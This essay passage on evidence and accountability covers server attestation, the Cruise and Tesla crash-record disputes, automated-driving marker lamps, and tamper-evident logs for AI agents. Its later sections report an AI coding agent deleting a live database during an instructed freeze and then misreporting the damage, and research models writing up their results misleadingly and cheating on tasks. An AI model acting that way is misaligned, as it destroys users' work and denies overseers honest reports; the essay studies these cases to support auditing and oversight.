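In October 2025, researchers reported that they had forged attestations after gaining physical access to servers. A forged attestation is worse than a bad log entry because the server can report an approved measurement while running different software. The phone still finds a matching entry in the log, and researchers who study the log find nothing unusual.

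In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to Hess and colleagues, AMD similarly holds that its technology gives some protection against people with physical access to the machine, but not against advanced physical attacks.

This is a reasonable limit for many customers. A hospital that rents a server may worry mainly about hackers, other tenants and careless administrators, and it can expect the cloud company to guard the building against intruders. But a WhatsApp user may want protection from Meta, which owns the servers and decides who may touch them. Guarding the building doesn't show that Meta itself has left the machines alone.

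Meta acknowledges the danger from insiders in its paper, and points to physical security at its data centres, server monitoring and anonymous routing as protections. Meta also logs the identities of its processors, so that someone can't use a tampered chip from elsewhere without adding it to the log. However, Hess and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell from the log whether a listed processor is intact.

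Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures, third-party inspections when hardware arrives, and numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. A user who relies on an attestation from a distance therefore needs someone trustworthy to inspect the machine in person. Hess and colleagues would eventually like third parties to be able to verify these physical measures too.

Apple's threat model includes attackers with physical access. Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks the hardware again on arrival, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. A server must pass these checks before it gets the certificate that phones require. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process. This gives outsiders better evidence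 than a statement that the building is secure, although Apple chooses and pays the observer and the examiners.

In Google's data centres, Apple controls the software but no longer controls the building. Apple has good reason to watch for tampering by Google, because Apple made the promise to users. The hardware ledger and the second vendor also make tampering harder. The arrangement would fail if the companies cooperated against the user, but a single dishonest company would find it harder to cheat than if it controlled both the software and the building.

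If someone does tamper with a server, the remaining protection is non-targetability, which means the attacker can't choose in advance whose requests reach that server. This is useful but weaker than it sounds. If an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and each request goes to a server at random, a person who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of reaching the compromised server at least once. The relay hides only the person's network address, and the messages in a family's group chat may well show whose family it is.

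### When approved software misbehaves

Even a perfect attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of mistakes, as a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute demonstrated this year. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery of the flaw, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found that a server did not check something properly as it started. This let Selmanaj write files with the highest privileges and divert data linked to AI requests to another machine, even though approved software was assumed to keep data inside the server. A correct measurement of the software can still help people find out which servers have the flaw.

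Software can also send data out by design. If a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, a model inside the TEE can write a search query and send it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, and says that it does not link them to the user's identity. Users can read the queries afterwards or turn the feature off. But five queries can hold 500 characters, enough for a name and a medical condition, and what they include depends on the model. Attestation can show that the approved model and its limits were in place, but not that the model left such details out of its queries.

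Attestation also doesn't show what a model did with a particular request. Suppose WhatsApp's assistant summarises a long chat and omits a message saying that dinner has moved to eight o'clock. The attestation would still be valid, because the right software produced the bad summary. An investigator would need a record of the messages and the summary, which a stateless server deliberately doesn't keep.

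The optional report on the user's phone fills part of this gap because it saves both the request and the answer. But it uses the latest available version of each message and redacts messages that are no longer available, so it may not show exactly what the model received. In Meta's description, the processor signs the measurement and the connection key, but not the messages or the summary. A user who exported the report could therefore give a court strong evidence of which software was running, but the hardware would not have signed the record of what that software wrote.

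## Recorders and signal lamps in automated cars

A self-driving car needs to keep a record so that people can find out after a crash what it sensed and what it did next, whereas a cloud service can protect its users by keeping no record of their requests. However, an injured pedestrian usually has none of the car's data and depends on whoever holds it.

### What the car and its maker store

The older device is the event data recorder (EDR), which saves measurements such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. Its main purpose is research into crashes and injuries. Under UN Regulation 160, published by the UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules), the data is anonymous and omits the vehicle's identification number and location, the driver's details, and the date and time. Whoever reads out the file therefore has to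 document which car and which crash it came from.

The EDR dates from a time when a person was always driving. A newer device, the data storage system for automated driving, records when the automated system took control, when it gave control back, and why. In 2022 a UNECE working party agreed that this recorder was primarily for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. Courts could also use the data to decide who was liable.

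The most detailed records are the maker's own: video from the car's cameras, data from its other sensors and the software's internal logs. The maker largely decides what to record and in what format, and often no one else has the tools to read these records.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash | Whoever has the car | Anyone with a suitable reader and legal permission |
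| Automated-driving recorder | When the system was driving and why it stopped | Whoever has the car, or a company if the data are stored elsewhere | The same people, though national law decides who gets permission |
| Maker's logs and video | What the sensors captured and how the software responded | The maker or the fleet's operator | The company, and anyone it chooses or is forced to show |

The records that outsiders can get most easily reveal the least about what happened. Outsiders depend on the company for the rest, as regulators of the robotaxi company Cruise found in 2023.

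### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and put her in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet before stopping.

Cruise had good evidence of all this. The company describes a 45-second, nine-pane video that showed the car pulling forward after the collision. The later dispute was about what Cruise had told its regulators and what the regulators had seen.

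Cruise had one day under the reporting rules at the time to send the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a first report on the crash with "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The U.S. Department of Justice later set out what Cruise supplied over the first ten days. The last row of the table comes from Smith (2024), a legal scholar who wrote about Cruise's internal investigation.

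| When | What NHTSA received | Did it disclose the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | A spoken summary by videoconference | No |
| Same meeting | The video | No, because technical difficulties kept that part from playing |
| 3 October, afternoon | The one-day report | No |
| 3 October | A copy of the video | Yes, to anyone who watched it |
| Ten days after the crash | A further report | No, and it did not correct the first one |
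| 30 days after the crash | The 30-day report | Yes |

NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day, but the report accompanying the file did not mention the most important thing in it. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting as long as the company keeps to the terms.

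According to Luu's summary of the report on Cruise's internal investigation, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claimed that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident video, without the dragging, and had not disclosed that the car moved again after the first impact. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, in its meetings with regulators. According to Fortune (2024), connection problems sometimes prevented this, and Cruise's staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video, because it was fixated on shifting the blame to the human driver.

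These accounts don't entirely contradict each other. Cruise's staff may have pressed play while the officials saw only part of the video. Cruise could have sent the file before each meeting, and the agency could have returned a signed receipt containing the file's hash. Nobody could then have disputed which version the agency had, although the receipt wouldn't show whether anyone had watched it to the end.

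Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings on 3 October. That finding is hard for an outsider to assess. Smith points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own. The firm did fault Cruise, however, calling its approach to its regulators "passive" and "nontransparent". The public can read the report because a judge at another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, ordered Cruise (2024) to file it with its proposed settlement.

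None of the cryptography described so far would have prevented this failure. The omission was in the company's description, which the regulator relied on, and the dispute was not about whether anyone had altered the video. A better reporting form might have required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether the car moved after first touching a person, so that the company couldn't rely on the video to disclose it. The regulator could also require the raw recording and have its own staff watch it, though this would take them a lot of time if fleets grow.

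Without the video, prosecutors would have found it much harder to show that the written report was false. A company also takes a greater risk by leaving something out of a report when it knows that an accurate recording exists and that a regulator may have a copy. Even so, for some time after this crash, officials had an incomplete account of what the cars might do to someone underneath them.

### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

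On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while looking for a phone he had dropped. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or change the award. In February 2026 she refused to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it.

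According to the local news site Hoodline (2026), court records show that Tesla's lawyers challenged part of that evidence, the recovered crash data that the plaintiffs introduced after a technical extraction. The word "extraction" suggests that the plaintiffs' side had to get the data out of a device instead of receiving a readable file from the company.

A plaintiff whose own expert extracts the data gains some independence from the maker, but the other side can then ask whether the extraction changed the data, whether anything is missing, and whether the expert interpreted the maker's format correctly. A hash of the stored data, taken soon after the crash and held by the police, could be used to check whether the data changed, but it would not help with the other two questions. The maker has an advantage in arguing about interpretation because it knows the format best, even when it no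 longer controls the data.

Even perfect data would not have ended the case. Tesla says a distracted driver caused the crash, not a flaw in its system. A recorder can show whether Autopilot was on and what the driver did with the controls, but a jury has to decide whether Tesla should have designed the system to prevent such a crash. Bloom's statement is about the evidence as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the recovered data mattered.

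Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). On 9 July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief urging the court to reverse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed another the same day and listed the appeal as pending that summer. The Chamber objects to punitive damages and to a supposed duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The court could decide the appeal on those points without addressing crash data.

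Cruise gave its regulator the recording but did not describe it truthfully. The Benavides plaintiffs extracted data and then had to defend it. In both cases, a rule specifying in advance what the car must store and how others could read it would have helped the people who needed the record.

### What the recording rules require

Two sets of rules already do some of this. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a lane but may prompt the driver to take over. An EU regulation from 2022 covers fully automated vehicles. Their minimum lists of data to record look similar.

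| Data | UN Regulation 157 | EU rule for fully automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| System switched on or off | Yes, including how the driver switched it off or overrode it | Yes, where applicable |
| Requests for human help | Requests to the driver, with the reason, such as a system failure or an unbuckled driver | Requests to a remote operator, and the operator's input |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end | Start and end |
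| Detected collision, or a signal that triggers the EDR | Yes | Yes |
| Manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop | Start | Start, and the safe state reached |
| Failures | Severe failures of the system or vehicle | Failures of the system or vehicle |
| Lane changes | Mainly those shortly before a collision or similar event | The same |
| Date and time | To the second, accurate to within one second | The same |
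| Position | No | GPS coordinates |
| Software version | Yes | Yes |
| Images or other sensor data | No | No |

These logs are designed to show who was in control. The UNECE regulation requires a car to preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp, so a reader can tell whether the driver braked before or after the system handed over control. The times are less precise, and an investigator who compares the log with a roadside camera could misplace the car by the distance it travels in one second. That distance is 36 metres at 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed for which the regulation sets a detection range.

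The logs contain little about what the car perceived. If the Cruise robotaxi had kept the log that the European Union requires, and had treated pulling over as a manoeuvre to reach a safe stop, the log would have contained the collision, the start of the manoeuvre and the stop, each with a time and a position. It would not have recorded that a woman was under the car. The coordinates might not have revealed that the car moved 20 feet, because satellite positioning can easily be wrong by several metres. But an official could have seen from the order of the entries that the car began another manoeuvre after the collision, which the first report to NHTSA left out.

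A recorder also has limited space, and both rules let new entries replace the oldest ones. The EU recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use, or about 14 a day. After a serious crash the car may never drive again, and both rules require the data in ordinary cars to survive an impact of a specified severity. The evidence is at greater risk after a minor collision, because the owner may keep driving and overwrite the relevant entries before anyone makes a claim.

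Both sets of recording requirements call for "adequate protection against manipulation" and give an anti-tampering design as an example. Neither requires tamper evidence in the form of a hash chain, a signature or a checkpoint held outside the company. The protection is meant to keep people from changing the data, but it doesn't guarantee that an outsider could detect a change if it failed. Under Regulation 157, the body that tests the vehicle for approval checks the protection. A court would then have to trust that the car in the case still matches the approved design, and that the design was meant to stop the right attacker. That attacker could be a thief, a dishonest owner or the maker, which writes the recorder's software and its updates. It is unclear from the rules whether "adequate" protection includes protection against the maker.

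Both rules require the data to be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port and the maker to explain how to read it, which is a substantial gain over a private format. But access depends on national law or, in the EU, on EU law, and neither rule gives an injured bystander a right to the data. TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes the aim as letting "authorised parties" retrieve the data. OICA, the carmakers' international association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 had no harmonised requirements for availability, access and retrieval, and noted that some countries wanted extra data, such as location. Carmakers may mainly want to avoid building different recorders for different countries, but the gap also affects victims, whose access depends on where the crash happens.

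### The new UN regulation

A broader set of rules is almost in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UNECE's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. CTV News carried a report that countries voted on identical rules under two separate international agreements, and that the United States, Canada and China belong only to the second.

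The version under the first agreement is draft UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in that agreement on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. A UNECE official expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

The draft goes further than Regulation 157 in recording what the car's sensors detected. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for a continuous series of measurements around a collision or other trigger, including sensor data, in addition to single time-stamped events. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft that negotiators proposed in April, requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

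A 14-second clip could show whether a pedestrian was visible before the car hit her, which the older logs cannot, but it would be less than a third as long as Cruise's video. It would have included the dragging only if the robotaxi moved off again soon enough. A fixed recording window suits accidents that end at impact, but an automated car can make a second bad decision afterwards.

Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must also be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. In a vehicle with controls for a human driver, people must be able to see on the car's own display when the system was switched on and off, although privacy rules may restrict the exact times. A driver at the roadside could then photograph the display before anyone else handled the data, and the photograph could be compared with the data later, much like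 a checkpoint. Robotaxis without a steering wheel fall outside this requirement, so a passenger or pedestrian would still depend on someone with a device to read the data.

The same document allows a company to store the data off the vehicle. A copy stored elsewhere survives a fire in the car, but someone in the position of the Benavides family might then have to ask the company for data that they could otherwise have tried to extract from the wreck themselves.

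The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its argument that the system is safe, and its monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. This is sensible for software that changes often and must work in situations no test track can cover. But it gives regulators a great deal of material that companies write about themselves, as Cruise did in its reports to NHTSA.

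Negotiators are still working on recorders. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists a November plan for a group to consider whether data survive fires after a crash and whether recorders trigger easily enough. The second question matters particularly to pedestrians, because a recorder that triggers only on a hard jolt can miss a collision with someone who weighs far less than the car.

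### Turquoise lamps

Recorders help after a crash, but a person about to cross the road may want to know right then whether anyone is driving. Some Mercedes-Benz cars have turquoise lamps in the front and rear lights and the door mirrors that stay lit while Drive Pilot, the company's automated driving system, is active. Someone still has to sit in the driver's seat because Drive Pilot can ask them to take over, so a passer-by can't tell who is in control by checking whether the seat is occupied.

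The idea dates back to at least 2011. Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that such a signal was debated that year, when Nevada was developing rules for automated driving. Bruce Breslow, then director of the state's motor vehicle department, called the signal the "Bresbulb".

Permission for the lamps is still piecemeal. Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why* reports that California allowed them on test vehicles for an initial two years, and Nevada on production cars of model year 2026 until the law changes. These permits let Mercedes fit the lamps but don't require other carmakers to do so. At the UN, the UNECE (2026) still listed marker lamps as an unfinished task in June. US federal rules allow an extra lamp only if it doesn't make the required lights less effective.

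The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) lists the permit's conditions. Mercedes must own the test cars and put one of its qualified employees in the driver's seat. The lamps must follow J3134, a recommended practice from the engineering association SAE. They may come on only when Drive Pilot is engaged or when Mercedes is testing or demonstrating them in a stationary car. If the permit lapses, Mercedes must disable them.

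The conditions cover when the lamps may be lit, but not how Mercedes must connect them to the driving system. A camera light can share a power line with its sensor, but automated driving has no obvious equivalent. The cameras and the steering motor may be running whether the driver or the computer is in control, and the difference is whose commands the car follows. The lamp could respond to the part of the car that selects between the two sets of commands, which would be better than relying on the driving program to report its own status. Even then, an observer on the pavement would have to trust the design, because they couldn't check it from there.

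### Whether the lamps help

California issued its permit "for the specific purpose of studying how other road-users interact" with the lamps, so it treated their effect as an open question. Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* (2024) mentions studies suggesting that road users would prefer automated vehicles to have extra lamps. That preference doesn't show that people know what turquoise means, and Smith thinks it unlikely that the public broadly associates the colour with automated driving.

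Pedestrians who understand the lamp might not act differently, and if they do, the change might not be for the better. Those who trust automation could step out sooner, while those who distrust it could keep waiting after the car has stopped. Researchers could test this by having the same car approach a crossing with the lamp lit or dark, at the same speed and with the same braking, and measuring when people step off the kerb. They could then ask the pedestrians what they had noticed, as Portnoff and colleagues did with the laptop light. If anything besides the lamp varied, researchers could mistake a response to a cautious or unusual-looking car for a response to the lamp.

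It is easier to argue that the lamp helps police. In California, the person in the driver's seat does not count as the driver while Drive Pilot is engaged, and several of the usual rules for drivers don't apply. An officer who sees someone playing a game at the wheel needs to know which rules apply, and the lamp shows from outside the car whether the system is engaged.

The signal works only if other cars don't use the same colour for something else. In a shopping mall in China, Smith saw cars from more than one manufacturer that had turquoise lights but only driver-assistance features, which require a person to keep driving. If such cars light these lamps on the road, the answer to an officer's question becomes, in Smith's words, "maybe no but also maybe yes". He asks regulators to watch for the colour on new, imported and retrofitted cars.

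The usual danger with a camera light is that it stays dark during a recording, but with a driving lamp it is more tempting to turn the light on when it should be off. A carmaker can do this to make an ordinary car look advanced, and a driver who wants to use a phone can do it to look like a passenger. So while a rule for camera glasses has to make sure the light comes on, a rule for cars has to keep it off whenever a human is supposed to be driving, as California's condition does for Mercedes.

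The two signals also indicate different things. The car's cameras may be on even when the turquoise lamp is off, since driver-assistance features use cameras too. A pedestrian can't tell from a lit lamp whether the car has detected her, whether it will stop, or whether the maker will keep the video.

The lamp could also provide a check on the car's log, because other people's cameras may film it. A small light on a pair of glasses would be less useful for this. If a shop's security camera shows a turquoise lamp lit just before a collision, and the maker later produces a log in which the human was driving, the two records conflict and somebody has to explain why. The maker could not change the shop's recording, but the recording would not reveal every error, because a fault in the car could make both the lamp and the log wrong in the same way.

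## Logs of what software agents did

Investigators can sometimes check a car's log against footage from a camera filming the road. A software agent, a program in which an AI model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, works inside computers, out of such a camera's view. Asking the agent is the easiest way to find out what happened when something goes wrong, but its answers can be false. In July 2025 the owner of a deleted database asked the agent what had happened, and its answers contradicted each other and the facts.

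### The Replit incident

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. The agent then deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing.

SaaStr describes the deletion in its own account, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it in a post on 20 July. In the post, which NDTV reproduces, Masad called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible".

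The agent's messages are much less reliable. In an early one, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent told Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since his last login. It later admitted that it had run a command without permission, and said it had done so because it "panicked". It also told him that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version because it had "destroyed all database versions".

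That was wrong, because the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it himself, but a Fast Company passage in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that describes a rollback covering database changes.

The agent first obscured the deletion and then exaggerated the damage. SaaStr calls this deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may have been mistaken about the rollback. The word "panicked" doesn't establish the motive either, because a language model asked about its reasons will usually produce a plausible answer, whether or not that answer matches what led to the command.

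Other details of the story rest on weak evidence. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles, but according to Tom's Hardware, that count came from the agent's admission. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, as Lemkin had alleged on X.

Lemkin had assumed that instructions would restrain an agent that could ignore them. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that Replit's architecture could not enforce a freeze. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit then used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so a mistake in testing could destroy real data. SaaStr admits that this had never occurred to it. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database, separate from the development database.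 This protects the production data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

Masad also promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. A good log would have shown much of this, including which command ran, on which database, and whether anyone had approved it. But a log kept in the same system can disappear during the clean-up. According to the documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also undoes the conversation with the AI, so someone who restores lost data may lose the agent's statements about it. Lemkin had documented the experiment on X as he went, so neither the agent nor Replit could alter or delete that part of the record.

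### Agents' reports on their own work

Models have become far more capable since then, but people still can't trust their reports without checking them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

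The models' write-ups made their work look better than the transcripts did. Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, based its method on that paper without acknowledging it, although it had searched the code for the technique's name.

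The first two write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could check every sentence and still be misled. The researchers found the omissions because they had the transcripts. They leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused.

Transcripts also affect which attempts count as successes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Sol is about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR is especially uncertain about these figures, but the gap shows that a finished piece of work may reveal little about how an agent produced it.

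Epoch AI ran its own test, so Owen and Bye had little reason to suspect the transcripts. A customer in a dispute with the company that ran an agent has more reason to doubt the log, because the company may have written it and may be able to rewrite it.

### Eight fields for every action

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business designed a recorder for such disputes. *Agent Flight Recorder*, released in September 2026, cites the Replit deletion as one of its motivating cases. The recorder intercepts each action the agent takes through its tools and logs it as an event with eight fields. The last column below shows what the fields might contain for an imagined deletion like Replit's.

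| Field | What it holds | Imagined entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Reset the database |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the proposal, and their verdicts | Rule on destructive commands: allow |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | None |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The reset command, in full |
| Effects | What changed or came back | All records deleted |
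| Context provenance | The material the agent drew on, and the environment it worked in | An earlier query that returned nothing; production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The agent's release and the database tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent requested the action, and with what authority | None |

An investigator could learn from this entry that the command ran on live data, that an automatic rule allowed it, and that nobody approved it, and would hardly need the agent's later explanations. The design also recommends a cryptographic signature for each human approval, since otherwise the log could name someone as the approver without proof.

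The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. The researchers argue that reasoning traces vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log them. These are good practical reasons, but in Epoch AI's test, this kind of log would have shown the repeated training runs without showing that the models had recognised what the repetition would do to their scores.

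Structured fields also make a log easier to search. The researchers planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the record of the automatic check on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. This improvement does not depend on cryptography, and the ordinary log was a plain text file rather than a mature audit product.

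### Proving that one event was in the log

The recorder links its events in a hash chain, so to connect an early event to the final hash, a checker has to work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree shortens this check by combining the hashes of many events, pair by pair, into a single hash called the root.

Suppose a log has eight events. The recorder hashes each event to get h1 to h8, and then continues upwards, with H standing for the hash function:

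| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R = H(e, f) |
| Two hashes | e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d) |
| Four hashes | a = H(h1, h2), b = H(h3, h4), c = H(h5, h6), d = H(h7, h8) |
| Events | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

A court already has the root R, and the operator wants to prove that event 6 was in the log. The operator hands over event 6 and three hashes: h5, d and e. The court then does the following:

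1. It hashes event 6 to get h6.
2. It hashes h5 with h6 to get c.
3. It hashes c with d to get f.
4. It hashes e with f and compares the result with R.

If the root computed from event 6 and the three hashes matches the log's root, event 6 was in the log in exactly this form, because a different event would lead to a different root. The three hashes are the Merkle proof. The court has not seen any of the other seven events. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million events needs about twenty hashes.

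A Merkle root can't protect a log if the operator can replace the root. The recorder therefore closes a batch after a set number of events, usually 100 in the tests, and hashes the batch's Merkle root M together with the value it computed for the previous batch. For the third batch, this value is R₃ = H(M₃ ‖ R₂), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch's recorded value no longer matches the one calculated from the remaining log.

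The recorder then posts each R to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can rewrite it. Posting R this way is called anchoring. The posted value is a checkpoint, like the hash that the regulator held in the café example, except that anyone can look it up. It is 32 bytes long and contains nothing about what the agent did.

### What the tests measured

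The researchers built a prototype in about 1,500 lines of Python and tested it on one Apple computer. Most of the events came from a program that imitated an agent's file edits, database queries and other actions. They added the protective layers one at a time and measured speed and storage over 30 runs of 10,000 events. They then tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions for each type of attack.

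| Log | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

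The researchers' main figures, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, are totals for the whole log. That is only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than a plain text log, a negligible difference next to most things an agent does, such as calling a web service. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a message to the blockchain, but a finished product could do this in the background.

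The hash chain failed to detect changes at one position in ten, the last, because no later entry exists to expose them. The 90% figure must also refer to tampering that left the later hashes unchanged, because a keeper who rebuilds the whole chain, like the forger of the café log, produces a second history that is consistent with itself. Showing different histories to different people is called a fork, and only the version with a public anchor detected any forks.

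These results mostly confirm that the code does what the mathematics predicts. The researchers wrote both the recorder and the attacks, and did not have outsiders try to defeat the recorder. They also replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, in which the full system added about 14 microseconds to the 2.4 that a plain log takes. But those sessions contained only 38 events in total, and no approvals or requests from other agents.

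The researchers estimated the price of anchoring by making 100 postings to a test network, measuring how much computation each one used, and applying assumed fees. By their estimate, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. If an agent produces one event a second, a batch of 1,000 leaves up to 17 minutes of events for which no outsider has a hash, at a projected cost of $0.23 on the cheap network. A batch of ten reduces that to ten seconds but raises the projected cost to $22.95.

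### What the recorder cannot vouch for

The researchers did not aim to make the log complete, so an agent that reached the database by another route would leave no entry in it. Someone checking the log could see a gap where an entire batch had been removed, but could not detect an event that the recorder never received.

The researchers suggest, as future work, running the program that passes on the agent's commands inside a trusted execution environment. An outsider could then use remote attestation to check that the program was the published version, instead of trusting the operator to have left the recorder on. A forged attestation would defeat this check, and an agent with a second route to the database could bypass the program unless the operator closed that route.

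The recorder also provides no assurance about entries it writes after an intruder takes over its host machine. Schneier and Kelsey's logs had the same limit. With this recorder, the intruder can also rewrite any entries made since the last posting.

This limit matters even more if the suspect is the operator, which controls the machine from the first entry. Anchoring stops the operator from secretly changing entries later, but not from recording false ones in the first place. It still helps, because a company that doesn't yet know which of its agent's actions will cause trouble has little reason to falsify any particular entry, and by the time it finds out, the hash is public.

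An operator might also delay a posting until it knows the outcome. The proposed remedy is for somebody to watch for late postings, so the design still needs an attentive outsider. If the operator loses the logged events, the blockchain proves only that a log existed.

### When something simpler is enough

A blockchain is only one of several places to put a hash that the log's keeper can't change.

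| Where the evidence is kept | Whom an outsider has to trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, which accepts new data but blocks changes | The company that controls the storage | Internal audits |
| A timestamping service, which signs a hash with the date and time | The service | Parties that have agreed on a service |
| A transparency log | Whoever runs the log, unless others compare copies | Parties that already rely on the same log |
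| A public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not rewrite its past | Parties with no prior agreement |

According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for a company that only needs to check for itself whether an employee or a faulty agent altered its records. Two companies whose agents regularly deal with each other can name a timestamping service or a transparency log in their contract, either of which may well be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

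A timestamp proves that a hash existed at a certain time, but an operator could have two versions of the log stamped and later produce the more convenient one. A transparency log makes this harder because both versions would appear on a list that others can see.

The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties had no prior agreement. When a stranger's agent deletes someone's records, for example, the victim has had no chance to negotiate about timestamping services. The blockchain shows which account posted a hash, but the agent's operator still has to publish which account is its own before the dispute. Otherwise, the operator could keep two histories under two accounts.

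The paper describes public anchoring as the only setup it evaluated that lets a neutral outsider verify the log without a middleman chosen in advance. That is true, but the researchers did not test any of the alternatives, so their comparison is based on argument rather than on their experiments.

### Showing one event without the rest

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute also records people's affairs in detail. A complete log of an agent that answers email or edits a customer database could contain names, messages and perhaps passwords. The operator may then have to choose between exposing its customers' information and withholding the evidence.

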